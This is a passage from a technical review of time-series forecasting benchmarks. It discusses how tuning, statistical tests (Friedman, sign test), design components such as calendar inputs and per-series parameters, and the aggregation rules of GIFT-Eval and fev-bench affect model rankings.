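Brigato and colleagues also tested the effect of the choice of horizons. For the ETT sets, Weather and Exchange, they left out one horizon at a time and averaged the MSE over the other three. TimeMixer is not in this comparison.

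| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.437 | **0.435** |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.418 | **0.417** |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.371 | 0.360 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | **0.318** | 0.323 |

Three different models come first, but only because of the Exchange dataset. On Exchange at 336 steps, DLinear had an MSE of 2.21, and the other three models had MSEs between 0.89 and 1.15. Zeng and colleagues got 0.305 by repeating the last value, and Qiu and colleagues got 0.328 with DLinear. The tuned settings therefore failed badly here, most of all for DLinear. Leaving out the 336-step horizon removes DLinear's worst result.

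Without Exchange in the same averages, PatchTST comes first by at least 2 percent, whichever horizon is missing. Four of the remaining five datasets are ETT sets, so this is little evidence of how PatchTST performs in general. But it weakens the claim that the choice of horizon decides the winner.

Leaving out a competing model has a more obvious effect. Without iTransformer, TimeXer would have the best average MSE. The TimeXer paper does not include TimeMixer in its comparison, although TimeMixer was already available. Papers on recent leading models also tend to leave out N-BEATS, which came second in the Time-Series-Library's own comparison both with shared settings and after tuning. Tuning changed the order in that comparison too. iTransformer came first with shared settings, at 0.342 against PatchTST's 0.373, but PatchTST came first after tuning, at 0.305 against 0.317. Individual scores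 also change a lot, as DLinear's did on Weather.

Charts can also exaggerate a lead. A radar plot has one spoke per dataset and joins each model's scores into a polygon. Qiu et al. and the iTransformer paper both plot raw errors on the spokes. On AustraliaRainfall, the five models' MSEs run from 0.838 to 0.855. If the spoke covers only that range, the leader is on the rim and a model 2 percent behind is at the centre.

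A wide range hides differences instead. On BenzeneConcentration, iTransformer's MSE is 43 percent higher than DLinear's, but the gap is only 0.0035, too small to see on a spoke that runs from 0 to 1. Brigato and colleagues recommend plotting relative errors with the same range on every spoke.

### The Friedman test

To show how easily a new model can look like a winner, Brigato and colleagues built one called iPatch. It splits the input into cycles, such as days, and applies attention across channels and then across cycles. Among six models, it had the best average rank and the second-best average MSE and MAE, results that are typically enough to claim an advance in a paper.

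They then applied the Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. It ranks the $k$ models on each of $N$ datasets and averages each model's ranks to give $R_j$. If the models are equally good, every $R_j$ should be near $(k+1)/2$. The test adds up the squared distances from that value:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

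With 14 datasets and six models, the factor in front is 4 and the expected rank is 3.5. The average ranks were 3.71 for DLinear and iTransformer, 3.57 for TimeMixer, 3.50 for PatchTST, 3.43 for TimeXer and 3.07 for iPatch, so

$$\chi^2_F=4\,(2\times 0.214^2+2\times 0.071^2+0^2+0.429^2)\approx 1.14.$$

If the models were equally good, a statistic at least this large would occur by chance 95 percent of the time (p = 0.95). It would have to exceed 11.07 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

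A p-value of 0.95 does not prove that the models are equal, because with only 14 datasets the test can miss real differences. Suppose one model is better and the other five are level. The better model would need an average rank of about 2.0 to reach significance. If it beat each rival on 70 percent of datasets, its expected average rank would be 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, which gives a statistic of only 4.8. The test would usually miss such a model, even though most forecasters would want to use it. The result is still strong evidence against a model that wins 80 or 90 percent of the time, as some of the original papers had reported.

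The Friedman test compares average ranks, so it also misses differences that cancel out across datasets. A model that does well on some datasets and badly on others can have the same average rank as one that is average on all of them. In the five-model comparison, DLinear came first on three datasets and last on five, and its MSE on ETTh2 was 30 percent higher than TimeMixer's.

To show that two models perform about equally, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the plausible range of the true difference lies within that margin. One way to estimate the range is with a bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the datasets.

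### The sign test

The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each has the lower error. If the models are equally good, each win is like a coin toss. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, and the probability of 11 or more heads in 14 tosses is

$$P(X\ge 11)=\frac{\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}}=\frac{364+91+14+1}{16{,}384}\approx 0.029.$$

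This is the one-sided probability. The two-sided probability, which also counts the case where iTransformer wins 11 or more, is 0.057, so the result just misses significance at the 5 percent level. Brigato and colleagues report 0.05 and call the difference significant. Their figure matches neither exact probability and may come from a table of thresholds.

The one-sided figure is defensible because Brigato and colleagues designed iPatch to improve on iTransformer, so they expected iPatch to win. But they tested all 15 pairs among the six models and found one significant result. If all the models were equally good, an average of 15 × 0.057 = 0.86 pairs would still be this lopsided by chance. With a strict correction for 15 tests, significance would require 13 wins out of 14. The correction would be unnecessary only if the comparison of iPatch with iTransformer had been planned in advance.

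Some of the 11 wins were very narrow. iPatch's MSE was lower by 0.13 percent on ETTh2, 0.10 percent on TDBrain and 0.05 percent on AustraliaRainfall. On ETTh2, iTransformer's best seed beat its three-seed average by about 1 percent, so different seeds could easily have reversed that win. With ten wins instead of 11, the two-sided probability would be 0.18. iPatch lost by larger margins, with gaps of 5 percent on Electricity, 12 percent on Exchange and 26 percent on MotorImagery.

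The coin-toss model also assumes that the datasets are independent. iPatch won on all four ETT datasets, but these are two datasets, each sampled at two rates, so the 14 datasets provide fewer than 14 independent tosses. The evidence that iPatch improves on iTransformer is suggestive at best.

### Objections and the replies to them

Brigato and colleagues expect critics to object that the settings may not be optimal, that the study leaves out influential older architectures, and that some models do win consistently on particular datasets. They reply that they did not aim to produce a definitive ranking. They chose recent models to examine recent claims of progress, and they argue that success on a narrow kind of data doesn't make a model generally better. If their settings are not optimal, they add, this supports their point that small changes in set-up can change the rankings.

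The last reply is weak because bad settings can change the ranking of models that really do differ in quality, as probably happened on Exchange. Such a ranking is no evidence that the models are alike. The preprint also has no naive forecast or statistical method among its baselines. Comparing the models with a forecast that repeats the last value would have revealed the failure on Exchange immediately.

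### Can the data tell you which model to use?

Even if no model wins on every dataset, the best choice may depend on the kind of data. Two earlier benchmark studies recommend models on this basis. Qiu and colleagues recommend linear models for series with a rising trend or a marked shift in their statistical behaviour, and Transformers for series with strong seasonal or nonlinear patterns. They also recommend models that use information from other channels when the channels are strongly correlated.

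Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) give similar advice in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, based on their benchmark, BasicTS+. They built it after finding that papers reported very different errors for the same models on the same data. For example, published MAEs for the traffic model Graph WaveNet on the road-sensor dataset PEMS04 ranged from 19.36 to 28.15, and their own run gave 18.80.

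Shao and colleagues argue that a complex network can learn a stable daily cycle that a linear model is too simple to capture. When the data drift or have no clear pattern, it instead fits chance patterns in the training data. They compared three early Transformers with three linear models at a horizon of 336 steps. On PEMS04 and PEMS08, where road traffic has a steady daily rhythm, FEDformer's MAE was 28 and 26 percent lower than the best linear model's. On ETTh2 and ETTm2, which drift, the best linear model was ahead by 4 and 8 percent.

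Brigato and colleagues object that this comparison left out PatchTST, the strongest Transformer of the time, although Shao and colleagues had tested it. In their full results, PatchTST and DLinear have almost the same MAE on ETTh1 (1.60 and 1.58) and ETTm1 (1.37 and 1.38). On drifting data, linear models therefore seem to have an advantage mainly over the older Transformers.

The other half of the argument, that Transformers do better on regular data, is also in doubt because the size of their advantage varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues ran FEDformer and DLinear on PEMS04 at the same horizon and got the opposite order, with an MAE on standardised data of 0.920 for FEDformer and 0.327 for DLinear. PatchTST beat DLinear in both benchmarks, but by 31 percent in BasicTS+ and only 8 percent in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark. Differences in training and input could explain the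 conflict. For example, BasicTS+ adds the time of day and day of the week to the data, while DLinear uses only past values.

Qiu and colleagues also give thin evidence about which neural networks suit which trait. They represent each trait with only the dataset that scored highest on it, so Electricity stands for seasonality and Solar, a set of solar-power readings, stands for stable statistical behaviour. PatchTST leads on Electricity at 96 steps by about 1 percent, with an MAE of 0.233 against 0.236 for the linear model NLinear. Crossformer had the lowest MAE on Solar at 96 steps, at 0.230, but at 720 steps its MAE was 0.721 against NLinear's 0.282, so the plot would have led to different advice at another horizon.

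Brigato and colleagues repeated the check, using Exchange as the dataset without a clear pattern and PedestrianCounts as the one with a daily cycle. At 96 steps, PatchTST had a lower MSE than DLinear on both, and they conclude that this contradicts Shao and colleagues' advice. Only the Exchange result does, and PatchTST's lead there is just 1 percent. Its 8 percent lead on PedestrianCounts is what Shao and colleagues would predict. Brigato and colleagues warn against broad conclusions from so few datasets.

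Their other results don't support a simple rule either. They measured how irregular each dataset is using sample entropy, which is high when similar stretches of a series are often followed by different values. DLinear came first on AustraliaRainfall and practically tied for first on BenzeneConcentration, the two most irregular datasets. On the third most irregular, TDBrain, it came last, with an MSE 19 percent above the best.

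The dispute over channels rests on better evidence. Shao and colleagues looked for pairs of channels with similar recent pasts but different futures. A model that sees only one channel's past must give both channels in such a pair nearly the same forecast, so it needs more information to tell them apart. These pairs are common among traffic sensors and rare in ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange.

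They then ran AGCRN, a network that mixes data from related sensors, with and without the mixing step. Mixing cut the MAE by 6 percent on each of two traffic datasets but raised it by 8 percent on Exchange and 21 percent on ETTm1. Only the mixing step changed, so the differences can be attributed to it.

Brigato and colleagues found no such connection when they compared iTransformer, which uses information from other channels, with PatchTST, which does not. They measured channel similarity as the share of total variation that a single common pattern explains. MotorImagery has the least similar channels of the 14 datasets, at 31 percent, yet iTransformer had its largest win there, with an MSE of 0.47 against PatchTST's 2.05 at 96 steps.

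However, the measure is not comparable between datasets. With 64 unrelated channels, a common pattern would explain only about 2 percent of the variation by chance, so 31 percent is a lot, but with the seven channels of an ETT set it would explain 14 percent. Two other datasets have only one channel, so they automatically score 100 percent and give a model no other channels to use. iTransformer and PatchTST also differ in more than their use of channels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the advice on channels, and that advice is also consistent with the Granger tests by Abdelmalak and colleagues.

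A trait-based rule would be more convincing if researchers fixed it first and then tested its predictions on many new datasets for each trait. Brigato and colleagues suggest starting with datasets that clearly separate the models, such as MotorImagery and BenzeneConcentration, since most of the others barely do. For choosing a model now, Shao and colleagues recommend two baselines that need little compute: a linear model, and STID, a simple network that learns a separate vector for each series to tell similar series apart. They consider a more complex model worthwhile only if it clearly beats both.

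## Which part of an architecture earns the gain

Equal tuning can show which model does best on a dataset, but not which of its parts is responsible. Moretti and colleagues looked for the responsible parts by changing one choice at a time in published models while keeping the rest fixed.

They sort the choices inside a forecasting model into four groups, which they call design dimensions:

- Model configuration: whether the parameters are global, local or hybrid.
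- Preprocessing and extra inputs: how the model scales the data, and whether it receives information such as the date.
- Temporal processing: the operation that relates the past values of one series to each other, such as attention or a linear layer.
- Spatial processing: the operation that relates different series to each other. The name comes from sensors in different places.

Papers mostly promote their ideas about temporal and spatial processing, while the configuration and extra inputs often appear only in the code. Moretti and colleagues tested on Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar, with three seeds each. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are MSEs for forecasting 96 steps from 96 steps of input.

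### Parameters that belong to one series

A hybrid model usually learns a short vector for each series and feeds it into the shared network along with the past values. The network can then treat two customers differently even when their recent consumption looks the same. Moretti and colleagues found by reading the code that TimeMixer has such per-series parameters in its normalisation step. Crossformer has them too, but iTransformer does not. The researchers removed them from TimeMixer and Crossformer, added them to iTransformer, and kept all other settings the same.

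| Dataset | TimeMixer, with | TimeMixer, without | iTransformer, with | iTransformer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | **0.151** | 0.180 | **0.139** | 0.154 |
| Weather | **0.164** | 0.178 | **0.154** | 0.170 |
| Traffic | 0.464 | **0.463** | 0.435 | **0.409** |
| Solar | **0.366** | 0.367 | **0.189** | 0.197 |

In their published forms, TimeMixer has the parameters and iTransformer lacks them, and TimeMixer leads on Electricity with an error of 0.151 against 0.154. iTransformer leads by 8 percent when both models have the parameters and by 14 percent when neither does. This illustrates the claim by Moretti and colleagues that configuration alone can reverse a ranking. The results don't establish which model is better, because the settings were fixed rather than tuned. In a later test with tuning, TimeMixer's error on Solar fell to 0.199.

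Series-specific parameters do not always help. On Traffic they raised the error of all four models tested, although TimeMixer's rose by only 0.001. Road sensors behave much alike, so a separate vector for each of the 862 sensors probably adds more noise than information. The channels of Weather measure different physical quantities, and there even a linear model, fitted directly on 336 input steps, had a lower MSE with separate weights for each channel (0.144) than with shared weights (0.174). The version with separate weights also beat every neural network in the comparison by MSE at all four horizons, although PatchTST was better by MAE (0.195 against 0.209 at 96 steps).

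These parameters also have a drawback, because a hybrid model has no vector for a customer who joined after training. Benchmarks that test only on series from the training data do not reveal this weakness.

### Calendar inputs and copied scores

Calendar inputs encode the time and date of each step, here as sine and cosine waves. iTransformer's original code uses them, unlike the original versions of PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer. Adding them to PatchTST cut its MSE on Traffic from 0.383 to 0.355 and on Solar from 0.225 to 0.196. Solar has a reading every ten minutes, so 96 steps cover only 16 hours, and the calendar inputs help the model locate those steps in the daily cycle.

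Calendar inputs alone can make one model appear better than another. In their original forms, iTransformer beats PatchTST on Solar by 12 percent (0.197 against 0.225), but when both use calendar inputs, they nearly tie at 0.197 and 0.196. Adding these inputs barely helped Crossformer on Solar and made it slightly worse on Traffic, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct old scores. PatchTST's errors on Electricity and Traffic in this comparison are close to those it reached elsewhere in the study with 336 input steps, so these runs may have used the longer window too. If they did, comparing PatchTST with and without calendar inputs is still valid, but comparing it with other models is unfair.

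Calendar inputs can make a pretrained model less accurate. They raised Chronos-2's MSE on ETTm1 from 0.919 to 5.667 when the model received 96 steps (one day) of data, but lowered it from 0.342 to 0.314 when it received 720 steps. One day is probably too little data for the model to infer how the calendar relates to the readings.

A score copied from an earlier paper brings along the rival's configuration, its inputs and its tuning, and the reader usually can't see any of them. The study by Moretti and colleagues contains a good example, because it gives four different MSEs for iTransformer on Electricity, all with the same horizon and input length:

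| Version of iTransformer | MSE |
|---|---|
| Parameters for each series added | 0.139 |
| Parameters for each series added, settings tuned separately | 0.148 |
| Original form, with calendar inputs | 0.154 |
| Calendar inputs removed | 0.167 |

A new model with an MSE of 0.150 would beat or lose to iTransformer depending on which of iTransformer's reported MSEs the new model's developers copied. Moretti and colleagues conclude that new results must not appear in the same table as old ones unless the set-up is known to be identical, for example because an outside platform ran every model.

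### Swapping the network's main operation

To compare temporal operations fairly, Moretti and colleagues gave every neural model calendar inputs and series-specific parameters and tuned each one. They also built a plain reference model that applies RevIN, encodes the input, passes it through one interchangeable module and ends with a linear layer. The module can be a fully connected network, a convolution, a recurrent network or attention. The input was 336 steps, except on Solar, where it was 96.

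| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | **0.125** | 0.148 | **0.345** | 0.197 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | **0.147** | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| Reference, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Reference, convolution | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.364 | **0.193** |
| Reference, Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |

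The reference models closely match the published ones. PatchTST has the clearest lead, beating the reference Transformer by 5 percent on Traffic, but that Transformer is level or slightly ahead at the three longer horizons. Excluding DLinear, the choice among these operations changes the error on Electricity and Weather by 4 percent or less, whereas removing TimeMixer's series-specific parameters had raised its error on Electricity by 19 percent.

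The reference models are simple, but they include the normalisation, the calendar inputs and, in most versions, a step that groups the input into segments as PatchTST does. Their success suggests that these shared components account for most of the gain in accuracy. The table omits the recurrent reference model because the paper reports its MSE on Electricity as 0.147 in the main results and 0.127 in the appendix, a difference larger than the gaps between most of its rivals.

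The main idea of iTransformer is attention across channels. When Moretti and colleagues replaced it with a plain feedforward layer that handles each channel separately, the MSE fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar and from 0.393 to 0.390 on Traffic, stayed at 0.171 on Weather, and rose from 0.148 to 0.149 on Electricity. They repeated the swap with three input lengths and four horizons, for 48 comparisons. The version without attention had the lower error in 35, the version with attention in ten, and the two tied in three. Five of the ten cases where attention had the lower error used the longest input, 720 steps.

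This result fits the earlier Granger tests, because the four datasets have either weak links between channels or enough history to make up for them. The four do not include the brain recordings on which iTransformer beat its rivals by a wide margin. Running the same swap on those recordings would show whether attention across channels produced that win.

### A card for each model

Moretti and colleagues propose that every paper include a forecasting model card, a short form that records the choices their tests changed. It extends the general model cards that other researchers proposed in 2019 for documenting machine-learning models. Their example describes PatchTST on Electricity:

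| Field | Entry for PatchTST |
|---|---|
| Input window | 336 steps |
| Can forecast series absent from training | Yes |
| Missing values | No special treatment needed |
| Parameters | Global, none specific to a series |
| Scaling | Standardisation of each series, plus RevIN |
| Extra inputs | None |
| Temporal processing | Attention across segments; cost grows with the square of their number |
| Spatial processing | None |

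Comparing this card with one for iTransformer would show that only iTransformer receives calendar inputs. The card takes little effort to fill in, and it would help researchers plan which parts to remove in a test. It omits the number of tuning trials, the source of copied scores and the handling of the last batch of test windows, all of which a reader would need to trust a ranking. Even a complete card would only identify a difference between two models without measuring its effect.

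### Testing thousands of combinations

Results from changing one design choice at a time may not hold in other models, because the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the model. Calendar inputs helped PatchTST but made no difference to Crossformer. Three studies from 2026 therefore tested many combinations of parts.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *TIMERECIPE*, crossed five choices: whether to normalise each input window, whether to split it into trend and season, which of five ways to present the input to the network, which of three network types to use, and whether to mix information across time or across channels. These choices give 120 combinations, of which the software can run 104 (the paper reports over 100). They ran more than 10,000 experiments, averaged over four seeds, on long-horizon, road-traffic and M4 data. In 92 of 102 test scenarios, the best combination beat every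 published model that the scheme covers, and its error was 5.4 percent lower on average.

Those figures are close to what random selection would give. The paper lists six combinations that correspond to published models. If those six had been picked at random from the 104, the best combination would fall outside them 94 percent of the time (98 of 104), and the best of the six would rank 15th on average (105/7), 14 places behind the leader. Zhao and colleagues found 90 percent and 13.7 places. The match is rough because the six are only examples, but the published designs seem to have done about as well as random picks. The 5.4 percent gain is also partly luck, because it comes from choosing the winner after seeing the scores.

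A fairer test is to choose the combination in advance. Zhao and colleagues trained a tree-based model to predict rankings from a dataset's traits and applied it to unemployment series that were not in the benchmark. In one test, its first choice had an MSE of 0.0950, compared with 0.0994 for PatchTST, the best published model, and 0.0854 for the best combination of all. Its second choice did better, at 0.0897, but its third did much worse than PatchTST, at 0.1310. The method is promising, but they tried it on only four tasks.

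Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Models*, cover more choices, with 49 components in 11 groups, including loss functions, language models and pretrained forecasting models. These components allow over a million combinations in theory. The researchers removed the unworkable ones and selected about 136 models per horizon so that every workable pair of components appeared together at least once. They ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 13 datasets.

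They then estimated how much of the variation in error each group explains:

| Group of choices | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Normalisation of the input | 63.0% |
| Reading channels separately or together | 11.1% |
| How the input is presented to the network | 7.1% |
| Loss function used in training | 5.4% |
| Splitting into trend and season | 3.2% |
| Attention across channels | 3.2% |
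| All other choices | 7.0% |

Everything that the paper counts as network architecture, including the attention across channels, explains 8.0 percent, compared with 63 percent for normalisation. But normalisation's share depends on which options were tested, and one of the four was no normalisation. Compared with that option, RevIN lowered the standardised error by 1.18 on the paper's scale, a similar method by 1.16 and a third by 0.63. If each option appeared equally often, dropping "none" would cut the variance between the options by about 70 percent. The two best methods barely differ. The 63 percent therefore shows that leaving out normalisation is a serious mistake, but few recent models make it, so the figure does not explain why one recent model beats another.

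Liang and colleagues also used their results to predict which combinations of components would work well on new data. With only fully connected networks, they report the best score in 10 of 14 long-horizon comparisons. However, they compared the average forecast of their top five choices with single models. Averaging lowers the error by itself, as was found in the forecasting competitions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the choice of components contributed.

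### Average, spread and best score

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CombinationTS*, object to both of the usual ways of comparing models. Fixed settings can handicap a model that needs different ones, and the best score of each model may reflect a lucky setting. They propose to report the whole distribution. They split a model into five stages, assembled more than 100 variants, and drew 600 test conditions, 100 for each of six datasets. A condition fixes the dataset, input length, horizon, number of layers, layer size and learning rate. Every variant of a component $\theta$ faces the same conditions $c_1,\dots,c_K$, and with $L$ as the MSE they report

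$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(\theta,c_k),\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(L(\theta,c_k)-\hat\mu\big)^2},$$

together with the lowest single score. A low $\hat\mu$ means that the component does well under most settings, and a low $\hat\sigma$ that it is insensitive to them. The spread covers settings but not random seeds, which stayed fixed in the main runs. Wang and colleagues checked three seeds on ETTh1 only, and the average scores there changed by at most 0.003.

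Their main finding concerns the encoder, the stage between the presentation of the input and the output layer, where a Transformer applies attention. They compared attention and a fully connected network with an "identity" encoder that passes its input on unchanged. A model with the identity encoder is a close relative of the linear models.

| Dataset | Encoder | Average MSE | Spread | Best MSE at horizon 96 |
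|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Identity | **0.439** | 0.042 | **0.364** |
| ETTh1 | Fully connected | 0.496 | 0.094 | 0.370 |
| ETTh1 | Transformer | 0.510 | 0.100 | 0.372 |
| Electricity | Identity | 0.189 | 0.028 | 0.143 |
| Electricity | Fully connected | 0.185 | 0.025 | 0.134 |
| Electricity | Transformer | **0.178** | 0.024 | **0.132** |

On ETTh1, replacing attention with a step that does nothing improves results by 14 percent on average across settings but by only 2 percent at the best settings, so the Transformer's main problem there is that it needs careful tuning. On Electricity, the Transformer does better on every measure. A likely reason is that Electricity has about a hundred times as many training windows, counting all its channels.

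Wang and colleagues call this the identity paradox and describe it as general, but their significance tests support a narrower claim. The identity encoder was significantly better than the Transformer on ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm2. There was no clear difference on ETTm1, and the evidence favoured the Transformer on Electricity and Weather. The pooled result is significant partly because four of the six datasets are ETT sets. A further test on Exchange doesn't strengthen the general claim, because the researchers tuned their identity models but ran the Transformers with published settings. The best identity model on Exchange also had an MSE of 0.083 at 96 days, slightly worse than the 0.081 from repeating the last value.

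Wang and colleagues also make a mistake that they warn against. They conclude that splitting a series into several time scales helps only if the network lets the scales interact, but they base this on a comparison between the best scores from TimeMixer's own paper and the simpler methods' averages over many settings. They acknowledge in a note under their results that the two are not directly comparable.

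### Where the three studies agree

All three studies find that no component is best everywhere, and that how the input is prepared and presented matters at least as much as the type of network. They also roughly agree on when attention helps. Zhao and colleagues found Transformers strongest on seasonal data with correlated channels, such as Electricity, where attention also did best in *CombinationTS*.

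The clearest conflict is over cutting the input into segments, as PatchTST does. In *CombinationTS*, segments had the lowest average error on all six datasets, but Liang and colleagues found that segments raised the error compared with reading single time steps. The type of network explains most of this conflict. In their results, segments substantially raised the error of language models and pretrained forecasting models, which *CombinationTS* does not include, but made no significant difference to fully connected networks or Transformers.

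The studies also disagree about normalising each window. Liang and colleagues found it by far the most valuable component, while Zhao and colleagues found that it made forecasts worse on the PEMS road-traffic data. Calendar inputs explain only 0.1 percent of the variation in *Beyond Holistic Models*, but they cut PatchTST's error by up to 13 percent in tests by Moretti and colleagues. Those tests used four datasets with strong daily cycles, whereas the 13 datasets used by Liang and colleagues include stock prices and monthly economic figures, for which the time of day is useless.

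An average effect therefore depends on the datasets and companion parts used to measure it. None of the three studies tests series-specific parameters as a separate design choice, so the effect of this hidden difference, which changed the order of TimeMixer and iTransformer, remains untested at this scale.

### The case for ranking whole models

Moretti and colleagues discuss the objection that testing components is unnecessary. ImageNet, an image recognition contest, and CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, ranked complete systems and drove rapid progress. The M competitions did the same for forecasting, and M4 drew attention to hybrid models without testing their components. On this view, good data, equal tuning and the same rules for everyone are enough.

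They accept that fair rules come first and that some designs are hard to take apart. But they reply that a small difference in configuration can change a ranking of complete models, and that researchers learn little from such a ranking that they can reuse elsewhere. Where parts cannot be fully separated, they ask researchers to state the differences and test the parts that can be removed.

The evidence only partly supports the view that fair benchmark rules would solve the problem. Giving every model the same inputs would have closed the 12 percent gap between iTransformer and PatchTST on Solar. But series-specific parameters are a legitimate part of a model's design, and no reasonable rule would forbid them. A fair ranking would therefore still lead readers to credit TimeMixer's score to its method of mixing time scales, when much of it comes from a few parameters in the normalisation step.

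Which component produces the gain matters little to a company that will use the whole model, but researchers who claim that a new component works need to rerun their model with that component replaced by a simple alternative and everything else unchanged, including the inputs and tuning. This takes far less computation than a study of 10,000 combinations, and for iTransformer it was enough to cast doubt on the model's central idea.

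## GIFT-Eval and fev-bench: turning many tasks into one ranking

Companies can choose among dozens of pretrained forecasting models, and most developers advertise theirs by its rank on two public leaderboards, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Each benchmark has about a hundred forecasting tasks. Developers run their models on all of them and submit the results, and the leaderboard combines each model's errors into one or two numbers. The way it combines them can change which model ranks first.

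### What the two benchmarks contain

Salesforce built GIFT-Eval (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), and Amazon built fev-bench (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025).

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 | 100 |
| Datasets, counting each frequency separately | 55 | 96 |
| Largest domains, by datasets | Energy (16), nature (9), cloud computing (8) | Energy (26), cloud computing (20), retail (20) |
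| Time between readings | 10 seconds to 1 year | 1 minute to 1 year |
| Horizon | 6 to 900 steps | 5 to 288 steps |
| Test windows | Non-overlapping, from the last 10 percent of each dataset | 1 to 20 per task |
| Tasks with covariates | 0 | 46 |
| Error measures | MASE, weighted quantile loss | MASE, scaled quantile loss |

Both benchmarks cover the same seven domains. Aksu and colleagues count 23 datasets in GIFT-Eval, while Salesforce's own web page gives 28. Shchur and colleagues count 55, treating hourly and daily versions of the same data as two datasets.

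GIFT-Eval gets 97 tasks from 55 datasets by using some of them at several forecast horizons. Well-known datasets such as M4 keep their usual horizon. Most others have short, medium and long horizons, with the medium 10 times and the long 15 times the length of the short. For hourly series, these are 48, 480 and 720 steps. If every dataset has either one horizon or all three, then 21 datasets have three and supply 63 of the 97 tasks.

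Every task has the same weight, whatever its size. GIFT-Eval has about 144,000 series, and 48,000 of them are M4's monthly series, which form a single task. Another 22 series, with readings every ten seconds, form six tasks because they come from two datasets with three horizons each. Together, those 22 series have six times the weight of M4's monthly series.

Shchur and colleagues avoided repeating a dataset at several horizons, but they still use the same source at several frequencies. The ETT data and the electricity data from the Texas grid operator ERCOT each appear at four frequencies, and 15 tasks come from one collection of server-monitoring data.

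The number of test windows also differs. The last tenth of a series with 17,420 hourly values has room for 36 separate windows of 48 steps but only two of 720, so GIFT-Eval's long-horizon results rest on few windows. fev-bench uses up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than ten series and one for those with more than 2,000. Eight of its tasks have a single window, including all three that use the M5 sales data, so they have the same single-window risk as the M5 competition.

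The biggest difference is in covariates, which are inputs other than the past of the series itself, such as prices, holidays or weather. GIFT-Eval has none. In fev-bench, 30 tasks have covariates with known future values, such as planned promotions, 24 have covariates known only up to the forecast origin, and 19 have fixed ones, such as a shop's location. Some tasks have more than one kind. On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2 with and without them, and the covariates cut its error by about 10 percent. Some of this gain may be unrealistic. In the two air-quality tasks, for example, the inputs treated as known in advance are weather data that accompany the measurements, a problem that also affects some of Neupane's set-ups. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) adds contextual information, such as temporary excursions and shifts in level, to 10,000 test cases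 from GIFT-Eval.

### From a hundred errors to one score

Both benchmarks first compute a model's error on each task, using MASE for single-value forecasts. For forecasts of a range, GIFT-Eval uses weighted quantile loss, which divides the total quantile loss by the sum of the absolute actual values, so a product that sells 1,000 units a day counts for far more than one that sells ten. fev-bench uses scaled quantile loss, which, like MASE, divides each series' loss by the error of a seasonal naive forecast on that series' history, so the two products count about equally.

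Errors on different tasks still can't be averaged directly, because a MASE of 1.5 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Both benchmarks therefore divide a model's error on each task by the error of the seasonal naive forecast on the same task. A ratio of 0.8 means the model's error is 20 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

The remaining step is to average the ratios, but the arithmetic mean can give contradictory results. Suppose model A has an error of 1 on one task and 2 on another, while model B has errors of 2 and 1. Neither model should rank higher, since they have the same two errors on opposite tasks.

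| Comparison | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error divided by B's | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| B's error divided by A's | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean of the error ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so each model appears 25 percent worse when the other is the baseline. The geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ ratios, here $\sqrt{0.5\times 2}=1$, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out.

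The same problem arises when both models' errors are divided by a baseline's. If the seasonal naive forecast has errors of 2 and 4 on the two tasks, A's ratios are 0.5 and 0.5 and B's are 1 and 0.25. The arithmetic means are 0.5 and 0.625, so A wins. If the baseline's errors are 4 and 2 instead, B wins by the same margin, although neither model's forecasts have changed. The geometric mean is 0.5 for both models in both cases.

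Write $E_{rj}$ for the error of model $j$ on task $r$, $E_{r\beta}$ for that of the seasonal naive forecast and $R$ for the number of tasks. The geometric mean and the skill score are

$$G_j=\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R},\qquad S_j=1-G_j .$$

GIFT-Eval publishes $G_j$, where lower is better, and fev-bench publishes $S_j$ as a percentage, where higher is better. A GIFT-Eval score of 0.4557 corresponds to a skill score of 54.4 percent. To limit the effect of extreme results, fev-bench clips each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. Even so, one task at the upper limit raises the mean ratio over 100 tasks by 4.7 percent.

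### Average rank and win rate

GIFT-Eval also ranks the models on each task and averages the 97 ranks. In fev-bench the counterpart is the win rate, the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting half. Shchur and colleagues prove that the two give the same order. With $M$ models and an average rank of $\bar r_j$, the win rate is

$$W_j=1-\frac{\bar r_j-1}{M-1}.$$

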